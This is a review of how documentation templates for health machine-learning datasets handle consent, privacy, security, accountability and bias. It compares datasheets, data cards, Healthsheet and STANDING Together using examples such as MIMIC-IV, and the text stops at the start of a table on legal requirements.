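# Documentation Standards for Health Machine-Learning Datasets: Reporting Consent, Privacy and Bias

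## What dataset documentation is and what makes health data different

A machine-learning dataset is a collection of examples from which a computer program, the model, learns to make predictions. In medicine, an example may be a chest X-ray, a row of blood results or the whole record of a hospital stay. In many datasets, each example has a label, which is the answer the model should learn to give, such as a diagnosis. The person or organisation that builds a dataset and makes it available is its curator, and anyone who trains or tests a model on it is a data user. The two often never meet. Dataset documentation is the curator's structured written account, for users, of what the dataset is for, where it came from, what it contains and lacks, how it may be used and who maintains it.

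A model reproduces the faults in its training data. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible, and the model has no access to what the labels stand for. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) describes an algorithm for allocating health-care resources. Its developers wanted to predict how much care each person needed, and used past health-care costs as the label. Black patients had historically received too few resources, so the algorithm systematically underestimated how ill they were. Even a perfect predictor of cost would have had the same fault. The review also mentions a tool for detecting acute kidney injury that worked less well for women because of a sex imbalance in its training data. Both are cases of dataset bias, a systematic distortion in whom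 a dataset includes, what it measures or how its curators label the records. The distortion can differ between groups of patients.

Testing does not reliably expose these faults, because users commonly test a model on a held-back part of the same dataset. In *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026) examined public collections of brain-tumour scans on which published models routinely exceed 98% accuracy. They trained a simple classifier on file properties alone, such as pixel dimensions and file size. It distinguished scans with tumours from scans without them with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each class) of 0.959, where guessing would give 0.5. The compiler of the collection had merged images from sources with different mixes of diagnoses, so a scan's source partly revealed its diagnosis. The networks in the study were not given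 those file properties, so the figure measures how strongly source predicts diagnosis, not how any network reached its result.

Users also cannot learn the history of the data from the files alone. A table of ages, blood pressures and diagnoses looks much the same whether the patients agreed to its use, never heard of it or never existed. Gibson, White and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance*, studied two tables, one on stroke and one on diabetes, from Kaggle, a Google-owned website to which anyone can upload data. Neither table came with any information on when, where, why or how the data were collected. The researchers nevertheless found 125 studies that had used the tables to build clinical prediction models, and evidence that three of the models had been used in clinical practice. Some papers supplied their own account of where the stroke data came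 from. According to Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes*, two papers attributed the data to clinics in Bangladesh, another to clinical volunteers and another to the electronic health records of McKinsey & Company. Close inspection of the tables revealed reasons to distrust them, including thousands of duplicated patients and suspiciously few missing values, but these signs could not show where the data came from.

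### The origin of the datasheet

The best-known remedy is *Datasheets for Datasets*, which Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues first circulated in March 2018. They borrowed the idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet giving its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Engineers need that sheet because a small, seemingly harmless variation in one capacitor can have serious consequences for the whole circuit, and the paper compares the spread of dataset bias through a machine-learning system to the effect of a faulty capacitor. It also draws a parallel with clinical trials, where mistreatment of people who had never consented led to rules on consent and review, and trials that lacked diversity led to drugs that were more dangerous or less effective for some groups. The case for datasheets therefore included consent and representation from the start,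 although the proposal was not specific to health.

A datasheet in this sense documents a dataset by answering a fixed list of questions. Chicco, Fabris and Jurman (2025), in *The Venus score for the assessment of the quality and trustworthiness*, count 57 questions and consider the list very demanding for curators of biomedical data. The questions cover a dataset's life, from the motive for creating it through collection and labelling to distribution and maintenance. Gebru's group wanted curators to read them before collecting any data. The group also advised against automating the answers, hoping that writing them personally would make curators reflect and change their approach. On lawyers' advice, it replaced questions explicitly about regulatory compliance with factual ones, so that curators would not have to make legal judgements.

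Later formats include the data card, a structured summary for several kinds of reader, and the Healthsheet of 2022, which adapts the datasheet questionnaire to health data. STANDING Together, the project behind the review by Alderman and colleagues, produced 29 consensus recommendations on documenting and using health datasets, with input from more than 350 people in 58 countries.

### What sets health data apart

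Most health datasets began as a by-product of care. Training a model on them is a secondary use, meaning a use other than the one staff collected the data for. A much-used example is MIMIC-IV, a database of patient records that the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston built from its own records with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Its curators, Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2023), concede in *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* that data quality is "understandably peripheral to the act of providing high quality care". Nurses and doctors record what they need for the patient in front of them. People who face barriers to reaching a hospital have few or no records there.

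Secondary use also affects consent. Informed consent is a person's agreement to a use of their data after being told what that use is. For research on existing records, an ethics board will often grant a consent waiver instead, which lets researchers use patient data without asking each patient. The Boston hospital's board granted one for MIMIC-IV. Later studies that reuse a dataset can also receive their own waivers. For *Stigmatizing Language in Gender-Expansive Patient Records*, which reused MIMIC-IV, the board at Rutgers University granted a new waiver on the grounds that the research involved minimal risk and used existing de-identified data.

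De-identification means removing or altering details so that records are harder to link to named people. A rare diagnosis combined with an age and a sequence of admissions may still point to one person. Linking a de-identified record back to the person it describes is called re-identification. Jiménez-Sánchez, Avlona and colleagues (2025) point out in *In the Picture* that reducing this risk conflicts with detecting bias, because users need demographic details to check whether a model works for every group, and the same details make patients easier to find.

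Someone therefore has to answer for the data after release. The data custodian is the person or organisation legally or otherwise responsible for the dataset. Users of MIMIC-IV promise to report any flaw they notice in the de-identification, so someone must be available to receive those reports. Kaggle, by contrast, relies on its community to report where data came from, a spokesperson told Retraction Watch.

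One patient usually accounts for many records. The version of MIMIC-IV that Johnson and colleagues describe holds 431,231 hospital admissions for 180,733 patients, or about 2.4 each, and every admission has its own laboratory results, prescriptions and notes. Together, a patient's records are more distinctive than a single entry. They can also make a test misleading if some are in the training data and others are in the test data. Vangala and colleagues found that the 3,064 image slices in the brain-tumour data came from only 233 patients, and that 95.5% of the test images that they could trace came from a patient who also appeared in the training data. A model can do well on such a test partly because it was trained on images of the same tumour.

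Finally, the labels rest on clinical judgement. A biopsy can confirm some diagnoses, but many labels record what an expert thought an image showed, and experts differ. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues report that even "opacity", a routine word in chest radiology, means different things in different countries and sometimes has no direct translation.

### One record, from the ward to the model

An imaginary woman of 50 enters intensive care in Boston in 2012. Her record begins in the hospital's systems, where staff enter orders, measurements, notes and bills. The next steps in this example follow Johnson and colleagues' account of building MIMIC-IV.

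In the first step, extraction, the curators selected every patient admitted to the emergency department or an intensive care unit between 2008 and 2019, except those under 18 at their first visit and those on a list of people requiring enhanced protection. Our patient is included. The tables show no gap where patients on the protected list were left out, so users know of that exclusion only because the curators documented it.

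They also matched patients to the Massachusetts death registry by name, social security number and date of birth, accepting some approximate matches, and linked 65,805 people. They then withheld any death more than a year after the patient's last discharge. If the woman's date of death is blank, she may have died two years after her last discharge, or sooner in another state, since the registry covers only Massachusetts. A user without this explanation could easily assume she was still alive.

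The next step is de-identification. A random number replaces the woman's hospital number, and software shifts all her dates by the same offset. This preserves the interval between her operation and her discharge but hides the true dates. Her stay may now fall in the year 2150, with a note that the true date lies somewhere in 2011–2013. The software also replaces any names or other identifiers it finds in free text with three underscores. The curators deleted two sections from the discharge summaries, Social History and Discharge Instructions, because these carried a higher risk of re-identification. Clinicians usually write about smoking, work and living conditions in Social History. Without a record of the deletion, a user might conclude that the doctors had never asked about these topics.

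The software is good but not perfect. People who read 2,238 reports from MIMIC-CXR, a collection of chest X-rays from the same hospital, found eight identifying fragments that the automated method had missed, according to *Enhancing diagnostic deep learning via self-supervised pretraining on large-scale, unlabeled non-medical images*.

Labels in health datasets come from several sources. In MIMIC-IV, trained staff read the signed notes and assign up to 39 diagnosis codes per stay for billing. The codes are ranked, but Johnson and colleagues warn that the billing department has little incentive to rank them accurately, so the first code may not be the patient's main illness. If the patient also had a chest X-ray, its label in MIMIC-CXR came from a program that processed the radiologist's report, not the image itself, and marked each of 14 findings as positive, negative or uncertain.

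Image labels can be wrong more often than a dataset's documentation states. For *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* (2019), a radiologist looked at about 700 images from two collections. In one of them, ChestXray14, the share of positive labels that were correct was mostly 10% to 30% lower than the original documentation had stated.

Health data are also released under conditions. To obtain MIMIC-IV, a user must complete a course in research with human participants and sign an agreement to safeguard the data and not to share them or try to re-identify patients. The curators cannot publish the whole process of building the dataset because it contains sensitive patient information. Outsiders therefore cannot rerun that process and must rely on the documentation for much of what was done.

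Other people then build on the dataset. *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* (2019) presents the Boston X-rays in a simpler image format, with labels. The reports behind those labels stay in the parent dataset, so a user who doubts a label has to go back there. MIMIC-IV overlaps in time with its predecessor, MIMIC-III, but the curators gave every patient a new number, so someone who pools the two may count our patient twice and have no way to notice. To prevent this, the curators published a subset of MIMIC-III that leaves out everyone in MIMIC-IV.

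Such care is rarer once datasets are copied and combined. The brain-tumour scans had lost their patient identifiers by the time they reached Kaggle, and Vangala and colleagues recovered many of them only by matching images one by one to the original release. Kirchhoff, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Collections*, pooled 1,034 public datasets of three-dimensional medical scans, about 565,000 images, and found at least 118,000 duplicate pairs. They show how duplicates arise with the example of LiTS, a dataset whose liver scans went into two larger collections, AbdomenCT-1K and CT-ORG, both of which later went into a third, AbdomenAtlas 1.1. Whoever compiles each collection can drop a patient number, a licence term or a note on consent, and the end user then has to work out where a scan came from.

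### Does the template ask, does the curator answer, and is the answer true and sufficient?

Documentation can fail a reader in several ways. The template may omit a question about something the reader needs to know, which anyone can check by reading it. The list by Gebru and colleagues does include questions about whether people consented and how. A curator may also leave a question unanswered or write no datasheet, which can only be found by going through published datasets. CheXpert, a large collection of chest X-rays, first appeared without a datasheet. Some of its creators later co-wrote one, but Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues found no link to it from the dataset, so a user could download the images without learning that the datasheet existed.

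Checking whether an answer is true is harder, because it requires evidence from outside the document, such as a radiologist's second look at the images or an attempt to re-identify patients. Gebru and colleagues state that they did not intend datasheets as verification or proof of what a dataset contains.

An answer can also be true but uninformative. The datasheet for *AMPLIFAI* (2026), a collection of liver scans, includes the standard question about export controls and other regulatory restrictions. The answer given is "All data is sourced from publicly available repositories." That may well be correct, but it doesn't tell the reader what restrictions those repositories, or the hospitals that supplied them, had placed on the scans.

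The consent waiver for MIMIC-IV raises the same difficulty, although that dataset is much better documented. Johnson and colleagues report in one sentence that the hospital's board granted the waiver, but they give no reason. Later users of the dataset give their own reasons. *The influence of stress hyperglycemia on consciousness disturbance* attributes the waiver to anonymisation, and *Machine Learning Approach to Predict Positive Screening of Methicillin-Resistant Staphylococcus aureus* adds that the project did not affect clinical care. Both may be right, but readers cannot tell from the curators' sentence. They also cannot tell whether the board considered the training of commercial models when it waived consent.

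## What the templates ask about consent, security, privacy, accountability and bias

The wording of a template's questions determines whether it would have prompted the MIMIC-IV curators to explain their consent waiver. The four documents that matter most for health data draw heavily on one another, but they differ on several points that would matter to a patient or a careful data user.

### The four documents

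Gebru and colleagues word the datasheet's questions to discourage simple yes-or-no answers. An early version put the legal and ethical questions in a separate section, but product teams tended to avoid them there, so the researchers moved them to the relevant stages of the dataset's life. The question on consent is therefore in the collection section, shortly after one about how much the data collectors were paid.

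Google's data cards, described by Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson (2022) in *Data Cards*, are made of blocks, each with a title, a question and a space for the answer. Blocks on the same theme form a row, and the answers become more detailed from left to right. The paper lists 31 themes, and Google Research's *Labs* page sets out the fields of a full template. The cards are for people who decide whether and how to use a dataset and can call on technical expertise. Pushkarna and colleagues recommend a different kind of document for members of the public who use the resulting products and may have supplied some of the data.

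*Healthsheet* (Rostamzadeh, Mincu and colleagues, 2022) keeps many of the datasheet's questions and adds others written after interviews with 21 experts. The two Google projects share an author, Pushkarna, and the *Data Cards Playbook* (Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Nanas, 2021) includes a Healthsheet template for healthcare datasets alongside its general one.

STANDING Together makes recommendations instead of asking questions. Eighteen of its recommendations concern documentation, each with at least a paragraph of explanation. They focus on bias and equity. Alderman and colleagues advise curators to use them together with Healthsheet and the datasheet, which cover more ground, so a subject may be missing from the 18 items only because it was left to the other two.

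The documents also differ in how they handle missing answers. Gebru's group tells curators to leave out questions that do not apply. Rostamzadeh's group asks them to explain every "N/A", and Alderman's group asks them to say which information is unavailable. So if a datasheet has no entry on consent, a reader cannot tell whether the curator thought the question irrelevant, did not know the answer or preferred not to give it.

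In the table below, "asked" means that a question, field or recommendation covers the subject directly. "Partly asked" means that answering a broader one would provide some of the information. The data card column is based on Google Research's list of fields and the 31 themes in the paper.

| Subject | Datasheet | Data card | Healthsheet | STANDING Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What patients learned about the use of their data | Asked | Not asked | Asked | Asked |
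| Whether patients consented | Asked | Not asked | Asked | Asked |
| Exact wording of the notice or consent | Asked | Not asked | Asked | Partly asked |
| How patients can revoke consent | Asked | Not asked | Asked | Not asked |
| Consent to the use of demographic data in particular | Not asked | Not asked | Asked | Not asked |
| Reason for using data without consent | Partly asked | Not asked | Partly asked | Partly asked |
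| Ethics approval | Asked | Not asked | Asked | Asked |
| Data protection laws followed | Partly asked | Partly asked | Partly asked | Asked |
| Measures against re-identification | Partly asked | Asked | Asked | Asked |
| Impact assessment | Asked | Partly asked | Asked | Asked |
| Data sovereignty of communities | Not asked | Not asked | Not asked | Asked |
| Contact or responsible party | Asked | Asked | Asked | Asked |
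| Errata | Asked | Partly asked | Asked | Partly asked |
| Retention period | Asked | Asked | Asked | Not asked |
| Means of deletion | Partly asked | Asked | Partly asked | Not asked |
| Security of storage in general | Not asked | Partly asked | Not asked | Not asked |
| Encryption, access logs or past breaches | Not asked | Not asked | Not asked | Not asked |
| Groups present in the data | Asked | Asked | Asked | Asked |
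| Who assigned the demographic categories | Partly asked | Asked | Asked | Asked |
| Groups missing from the data, and why | Partly asked | Partly asked | Partly asked | Asked |
| Devices that took the measurements | Partly asked | Partly asked | Asked | Asked |
| Who labelled the data, and how | Partly asked | Asked | Asked | Asked |

### Consent

In the datasheet, Gebru and colleagues ask whether the people concerned were told that their data was being collected, whether they consented to its collection and use, and, if so, whether they can revoke their consent later or for certain uses. For both notice and consent, they ask the curator to reproduce the exact language or link to it. A summary is not enough, because "patients consented to research" could describe a form that covers a single study of sepsis or one that lets a hospital pass records to a software company.

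However, each follow-up request opens with "If so" or "If consent was obtained", so a curator who answers no, as they would for any hospital records covered by a consent waiver, doesn't have to explain further. In response to a separate question on ethical review, the curator should describe the review and its outcome and link to any supporting documents. A link to the board's decision could be very informative, but a curator can also just name the board and write "waived".

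Rostamzadeh and colleagues carry these questions over almost unchanged. They add one about demographic details such as ethnicity and sex: "are patients aware / did they consent" to their collection and use? A general consent form may not settle this. A footnote in the paper explains that US health authorities usually call for demographic data but do not require consent forms to cover them, although an ethics board may. The question unhelpfully combines awareness with consent. A patient who tells a receptionist her ethnicity knows the hospital has it, so a curator could answer yes even though she never agreed to its release. Another question in the group is whether patients can have details such as their gender changed after collection.

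In STANDING Together, consent falls under item 1.1d, on the origin of the data, which calls for a description of "what individuals were told would happen to their data". The word "consent" appears only in the explanation beneath the item, so a curator who works from a bare list of the 18 items could overlook it. The explanation fills part of the gap in the datasheet, because it says the curator should report if nobody informed the patients or asked for their consent, or if no information about this survives. The last case matters for old or merged collections where nobody knows what the patients were told or whether they consented.

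Google Research's template has no field for consent at all, and none of the paper's 31 themes mentions it. This is odd, because the paper itself contains the most searching consent questions of any of the four documents. Pushkarna and colleagues use consent to demonstrate OFTEn, their method for generating questions on a new topic. The name stands for five stages: origins, factuals (the facts and figures that describe the data), transformations, experience (what happens in use) and a single example, written "n=1". The curator draws a grid with the stages as rows and the words who, what, when, where and why as columns, then writes a question in each cell that makes sense. For consent, the grid includes the following:

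- Who set the terms of consent, and when do they expire?
- How many of the data points came with consent?
- What happened where people refused, agreed conditionally or later revoked their consent?
- Which changes to the data do the terms allow?
- When must the curator ask people again?
- Which conditions and reasons justify using the data without consent?

The last of these questions, which the MIMIC-IV entry does not answer, appears in neither the datasheet nor Healthsheet. But a curator who fills in Google's standard template will never see it. This may be partly because Pushkarna's group wrote for people inside organisations who assess datasets, not for the people whose data they contain. A data card on its own is therefore a poor choice for a clinical dataset unless the curator adds a block on consent.

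### Two consent entries for an invented dataset

The difference that good questions make is easiest to see in an example. The Harbour Eye Set is an invented dataset of 52,000 photographs of the retina, taken from 18,400 patients at three screening clinics between 2015 and 2021. A weak entry might read:

> *Invented example, weak entry.* The ethics board waived consent. All images are de-identified.

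A full entry for the same dataset might read:

> *Invented example, full entry.* **Notice.** From March 2018, a poster in each waiting room read: "We may use your eye photographs for research after removing your name." The poster did not mention companies or artificial intelligence. We found no earlier notice, and the clinics took 19,000 of the 52,000 photographs before the poster went up. **Consent.** We did not ask patients for consent. The hospital's ethics board waived it on 4 May 2022 (reference HE-22-117). The board judged the risk to be minimal and agreed that we could not realistically contact 18,400 people, many of whom had moved or died. Our application described training models to detect diabetic eye disease, at universities and at companies. The board did not consider other uses, so users who plan one need a new approval. **Demographic data.** Reception staff recorded sex and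 ethnicity for use in care. The waiver covers the release of both, but nobody told patients about the release. **Objections.** Patients can write to the data custodian to have their photographs removed. Forty-six did so before release, and we removed their photographs. If others object later, we will leave their photographs out of the next version and ask users to delete their copies, but we cannot check that users do so.

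The weak entry may be true, but only the full one gives a company enough detail to decide whether its project falls within the approval. The full entry is less comfortable to read because it shows that more than a third of the photographs were taken when no notice was given.

No single template asks for all of this information. The poster's exact words answer a datasheet question, the paragraph on sex and ethnicity answers a question that Rostamzadeh and colleagues added, and the reference number and date follow the explanation of STANDING Together's item 1.4a. The board's reasons answer the OFTEn grid. No template asks directly whether the board considered companies, though the grid asks who may use the data under the terms of consent. A curator of health data would do well to add such a statement, since many patients would want to know about the difference between academic and commercial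 use.

### Privacy and ethical review

On privacy, Gebru and colleagues ask whether anyone can be identified from the dataset, directly or in combination with other data, and if so, how. Healthsheet's published questionnaire does not ask this, but it does ask whether the curators of a de-identified dataset took measures to avoid re-identification, such as removing patients with rare conditions or shifting time stamps.

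The reworded question is much easier to answer because a curator can list measures without judging whether they were enough. The MIMIC-IV team could describe its random patient numbers and shifted dates in a few lines. To answer the datasheet's original question, it would have to consider whether someone could identify a patient from an age, a rare diagnosis and a local newspaper, and write down its conclusion. Many curators would probably answer "no" without trying this, so the datasheet's version doesn't guarantee a better answer, but it does make the curator commit to a claim that others can test.

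Google Research's template covers this more systematically. Under "Redaction or Anonymization", a curator names the changed fields and the method, compares the values before and after, and describes any remaining risk and the human oversight of the process. The field for remaining risk is useful because it allows for the possibility that some may exist. A separate part covers sensitive data that nobody meant to collect but that someone could infer from the other data.

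In item 1.4a, STANDING Together asks curators to state which data protection laws they followed and in which jurisdictions, how they protected people's identities, which ethical, legal and institutional permissions they obtained, and how they govern the dataset. The explanation adds the name of each approving body, the date and any reference number, which an outsider can use to ask each body what it approved. The request to name laws departs from the datasheet, which avoids direct questions about compliance. A curator who writes that the dataset complies with a law is making a legal claim, but the reader has only the curator's word for it.

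The same item covers data sovereignty, which none of the other documents mentions. Data sovereignty is the right of communities, especially Indigenous peoples, to manage, use and protect data about their own members. Alderman and colleagues cite two sets of principles as examples: collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics; and ownership, control, access and possession. Questions about individual consent cannot replace this part of the item. Every participant from a small community might agree to a genetic study whose results then affect how insurers or officials treat the whole community, including people who took no part.

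The wording of items on impact assessments also determines whether a curator must disclose that none was done. The datasheet and Healthsheet both include a question about whether anyone has analysed the dataset's potential impact on the people in it, so a curator who has done nothing must write "no". STANDING Together's item 1.4c applies only "if" someone has already carried out a formal assessment of bias or societal impact, in which case the curator should include it, summarise it or link to it. The explanation lists several useful kinds, including data protection impact assessments and disclosure risk assessments, but a curator who has never done any of them doesn't have to say so.

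### Who answers for the dataset

All four documents ask for a name or an address, though not always for the same party. Gebru and colleagues ask who created the dataset, on whose behalf, who funded it, who hosts it and how to contact the person in charge. A data card has separate entries for the publisher and the owner, each with contact details, which helps when a university publishes data that a hospital controls. STANDING Together's item 1.1b asks for details of the data custodian, which is closest to what an injured party would need, because a contact address alone may belong to a research assistant who has since left.

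Naming a custodian is of limited use if nobody records what has gone wrong with the dataset. The datasheet includes questions about errata, how the curator will announce updates and what happens to old versions. Healthsheet covers versions in more detail, because clinical datasets tend to grow for years and other researchers often add their own labels. One of its questions is whether a new version leaves out any patients or data points from the old one, and why. The answer could reveal that a patient withdrew consent, although the question does not mention this. If the curator of the Harbour Eye Set removed a patient from the second version, anyone still using the first could find out.

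Healthsheet also opens with a question that the other documents lack, about whether anyone has audited the dataset and, if so, who did it and what they found. An outside audit is one of the few entries in these templates that do not depend solely on the curator's account.

Both Healthsheet and STANDING Together include items about the curators themselves. In STANDING Together, Alderman and colleagues ask curators to declare competing interests or state explicitly that they have none. For Healthsheet, Rostamzadeh and colleagues initially considered a question about the team's demographic make-up because it can influence which diseases receive attention. In the main text of their paper, they describe two questions, one on demographics and one on expertise, but the questionnaire in the appendix contains only the one on expertise. Curators who use the appendix as their form will therefore document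 less than they recommend in the main text.

### Storage security

Privacy measures change what is in a dataset's files, while security measures control who can access them. A dataset can be strong on one and weak on the other: names may have been removed from files that sit on an unprotected server, or fully identifiable records may be kept under strict access controls. A reader would learn most about security from three facts: whether the files are encrypted, so that only someone with the key can read them; whether access logs record who opened which files and when; and the dataset's breach history, which lists the occasions when someone obtained data without permission.

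None of the four documents names any of these security measures. The datasheet includes a question about who hosts the data, but not about how the host protects them. Healthsheet adds nothing on the subject, despite its focus on medical records. The closest text in STANDING Together is the governance part of item 1.4a, whose explanation invites curators to name any reference standards they followed, such as those of the International Organization for Standardization. A curator might mention a security standard there, but nothing in the wording prompts them to.

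The Google Research template is the partial exception. It has a field called "Security and Privacy Handling", where the curator lists and describes the methods used. Other fields cover access control lists, which name the people or groups who may open the data, and any training or application a user must complete first. A curator could describe encryption in the first field, but because that field covers both security and privacy, they could also fill it in by describing only the removal of names, without mentioning storage.

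The same template covers deletion in far more detail than the others. It has spaces for the retention period, the sequence of deletion events, the acceptable means of deletion, what the curator must do afterwards and any exemptions. It also has a space for a "policy exception bug", which reflects its origin in a company. A company can carry out such a plan on its own servers, but the plan would mean much less for a hospital dataset that thousands of outsiders have downloaded, because the curator can delete only the original. One of the exemption codes listed under retention is for anonymous data, so a curator who regards a de-identified clinical dataset as anonymous might claim the exemption and set no time limit.

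*Datasheets for Datasets* asks whether anyone told the people in the dataset that their data would be kept for a fixed period and then deleted, and how the curator will enforce that limit. Healthsheet repeats the question. If nobody promised a limit, the curator has none to describe. STANDING Together has no item on retention or deletion.

Publishing security details can be risky. Pushkarna and colleagues note that excessive transparency can expose a system to hostile actors, and Gebru and colleagues accept that a datasheet may create legal risks for the organisation behind it. Naming the software and version on a hospital's server would help an attacker. But a curator can still state that the files are encrypted, that the host logs every download, how long it keeps the logs and whether any breach has occurred, without helping anyone to break in. Breach history needs its own question because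 it is the item curators have most reason to omit, even though patients have most reason to want it.

For many research datasets, the weakest point in security is probably a copy downloaded to a user's laptop, not the curator's server. The datasheet and Healthsheet include questions about the terms of use, where a curator might describe the safeguards that users must adopt. None of the four documents includes a question about whether anyone checks that users adopt them.

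### Bias: who is in the data

All four documents call for a description of the groups in the dataset. The datasheet includes a question on whether the dataset identifies subpopulations, for example by age or gender, how it identifies them, and how they are distributed. That may be enough for a collection of film reviews, but in medicine it also matters a great deal who decided which group a patient belonged to.

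Rostamzadeh and colleagues ask for the source of each category, such as the patient's own report, an investigator's observation or the electronic record, and the reason for collecting it. STANDING Together's item 1.2b asks for similar information, plus the share of people recorded as "unknown", "other" or "prefer not to say". If a dataset lists 4% of patients as Black and 30% as unknown, the true proportion of Black patients could be anywhere from 4% to 34%, and a user who reads only the first number may underestimate it.

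Pushkarna and colleagues advise asking each question at three levels of detail, and they use sensitive attributes as an example. The curator first states whether the dataset contains any such attributes, then whether the team collected each one on purpose or someone could infer it from other data, and finally why it is there and how it might affect use. The group found that the broadest questions were the easiest to answer but the least useful. Curators found the detailed questions hard because they had to put into words what they had never written down.

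The second level is especially relevant to medicine because, as Alderman and colleagues note, algorithms have inferred attributes such as race without explicit training to do so. A set of images can therefore carry information about race even if the accompanying table has no column for it. Google's template has a place to record this, but its checklist of sensitive attributes suits health data poorly. The example in the paper includes race, ethnicity, religion, sexual orientation and disability, but the checklist on Google Research's page has none of them, so a curator would have to enter them under "Others".

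Under item 1.2a of STANDING Together, curators should identify any groups they know to be missing from the dataset and explain why. Some absences are harmless, such as the absence of adults from a set of children's X-rays. Others arise because people could not take part. Alderman and colleagues give the example of people with impaired mobility, who may find it harder to attend a trial's screening appointment. Item 1.3e covers barriers created by the way data are collected, such as questionnaires available only in certain languages and clinics that only some people can reach.

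Healthsheet addresses the same problem with more concrete questions, such as which languages the researchers used with patients and whether someone with a motor disability could take part. Rostamzadeh and colleagues had worked with two datasets on multiple sclerosis, a disease that can cause tremor and impair sight, and one of them came from a smartphone app. Patients whose hands shake may struggle with such an app, so the people with the most severe symptoms could be the least likely to appear in the data. A third question covers inclusion criteria. The body of the paper also suggests describing how the researchers recruited people, but the published form leaves this out and asks about inclusion criteria only for data from a clinical study. A curator of ordinary hospital records can therefore skip the question, although a separate one covers records that the curator removed during processing.

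Item 1.2c deals with the conflict between detecting bias and protecting privacy. Curators should include data on attributes that may affect health outcomes, such as ethnicity, disability or income. Where this could identify or endanger people, they should give totals for the whole dataset instead. The explanation mentions countries where disclosing a person's sexual orientation could lead to prison or execution. The compromise is sensible, but totals alone do not let a user check whether a model works for a given group.

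A similar limit applies to combinations of attributes. A dataset may include many women and many Black patients but very few Black women over 70. Alderman and colleagues discuss such overlaps in their glossary and in their advice to data users, but none of the 18 documentation items expressly calls for a count of them, and neither does the datasheet or Healthsheet. The data card comes closest, with a field for known correlations between attributes.

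### Bias: measurements, gaps and labels

A dataset that includes every group can still contain inaccurate measurements for some of them. Pulse oximeters, which clip onto a finger to estimate the oxygen in the blood, overestimate it in people with darker skin. Alderman and colleagues cite this under item 1.3d, which calls for reporting any known or potential bias from how curators acquired and processed the data, including differences in accuracy between groups. The corresponding question in Healthsheet is about the equipment itself, such as the make and model of an MRI scanner or the type of smartphone.

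A dataset that will stay in use for a long time needs both approaches. Under item 1.3d, the curator warns readers directly, but only about known problems. An oximeter's model number means nothing to most readers, but if a study finds a fault in that model five years later, anyone can check the Healthsheet to see whether the dataset is affected.

Healthsheet also includes questions about confounding factors, patterns that let a model reach the right answer for the wrong reason. Its examples are recording women at one site and men at another, and scanning healthy patients on one machine and sick patients on another. The merged brain-tumour scans described earlier had this kind of fault. A curator who checked where each diagnosis came from to answer these questions would have found it before anyone trained a model.

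STANDING Together is more thorough on missing values. Under item 1.3c, curators should report how much data is missing, of what kind and why, whether the gaps differ between groups, and whether anyone has filled them with estimates. For example, people in poverty may miss hospital appointments because they cannot afford the journey, which leaves more gaps in their records. If a curator fills those gaps with estimates based on other patients and does not report it, users will not know that some of the poorest patients' results are estimates. Items 1.3b and 1.1e cover other changes to the data, such as adding synthetic records and merging ethnic categories from different countries. Item 1.1f covers changes over time, such as a hospital introducing a new blood test.

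Healthsheet covers labels in the most detail. The curator first states whether the label is a gold standard, such as a cancer diagnosis confirmed by biopsy, or a proxy computed from other data. For a proxy, the curator should give the definition used, since a condition such as acute kidney injury has several. If people assigned the labels, the curator also reports how many took part, their background and experience, the instructions they followed, how many of them judged each case, how often they agreed and how disagreements were handled. The curator also states whether the dataset includes every individual judgement, which lets users see which cases the experts disagreed on, or only the final verdict.

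The data card has comparable fields, including the labellers' expertise, language, location and gender, and the rule for settling disagreements. A datasheet requires only that the curator describe the label and any labelling process in general terms.

The health-care algorithm that used past costs as a stand-in for medical need is a good test of these questions. A datasheet would have shown that the label was cost but would not have required the curator to comment on it. In a Healthsheet, the curator would have had to identify cost as a proxy and explain how it was computed. Only STANDING Together, in item 1.3f, recommends that the curator highlight labels at high risk of bias. It gives proxy variables as an example, and its explanation mentions using cost to estimate need. A curator who followed it would have had to write down the assumption that caused the harm, that patients who cost more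 are sicker, but might not have seen what was wrong with it.

The general weakness of the bias items is that they don't require curators to look for bias. Alderman and colleagues ask for "known or expected" sources of bias and advise curators to disclose when in doubt, a stricter standard than in the other documents, but none of their 18 items requires a search. The nearest, item 1.4c, applies only to assessments that someone has already made. A curator who has not looked for bias will therefore have little to report, and the entry may look just like one from a curator who looked hard and found nothing.

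### Later variants and study-reporting guidelines

More recent proposals have tried to make dataset documentation easier to use. The Healthcare AI Datasheet, which Siddik and Pandit proposed in 2025, is designed to be machine-readable and to fit regulatory requirements. The Venus score, by Chicco and colleagues, uses ten questions to give a dataset a score from 0 to 10. The score makes datasets easy to compare, but it leaves out details that are especially important for consent, such as what a waiting-room poster told patients.

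Other guidelines cover studies instead of datasets. TRIPOD+AI is for papers that develop or test models for diagnosing disease or predicting its course, CONSORT-AI is for randomised trials of AI systems, and DECIDE-AI is for the early evaluation of AI systems in clinics. Alderman and colleagues say their recommendations complement all three.

A study report cannot replace dataset documentation, because its authors often did not build the dataset. They can describe how they selected patients from the files, but they can only repeat what the curator wrote about consent and the data's origin. If the curator wrote nothing, some will guess, as happened with the stroke table on Kaggle.

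The 11 STANDING Together recommendations for data users address this point. Under item 2.1a, developers of a health technology should supply documentation for every dataset involved, or state that they cannot and explain why. If the researchers who used that table had followed this item, they would have had to state that nobody had documented where the patients came from. Under other items, developers should report the data's limitations and any mismatch between the dataset's purpose and their own.

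## What laws and regulators require to be written down

No law requires a curator to use any of the four templates. Several laws do require written records about health data, and some of those records cover subjects the templates miss, such as past breaches. But the duty usually falls on a hospital or the maker of a medical product, and most of the records go to a regulator or stay on file.

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers all kinds of personal data, the AI Act covers AI systems, and the European Health Data Space Regulation covers the sharing of health records. In the United States, rules under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) cover privacy and security, and the Common Rule covers federally funded research with people. A separate rule covers the certification of health-record software, and the Food and Drug Administration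 (FDA) reviews medical devices. The table shows the rules as of early December 2026.

| Law | Who writes the record | What it covers | Who can read it | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
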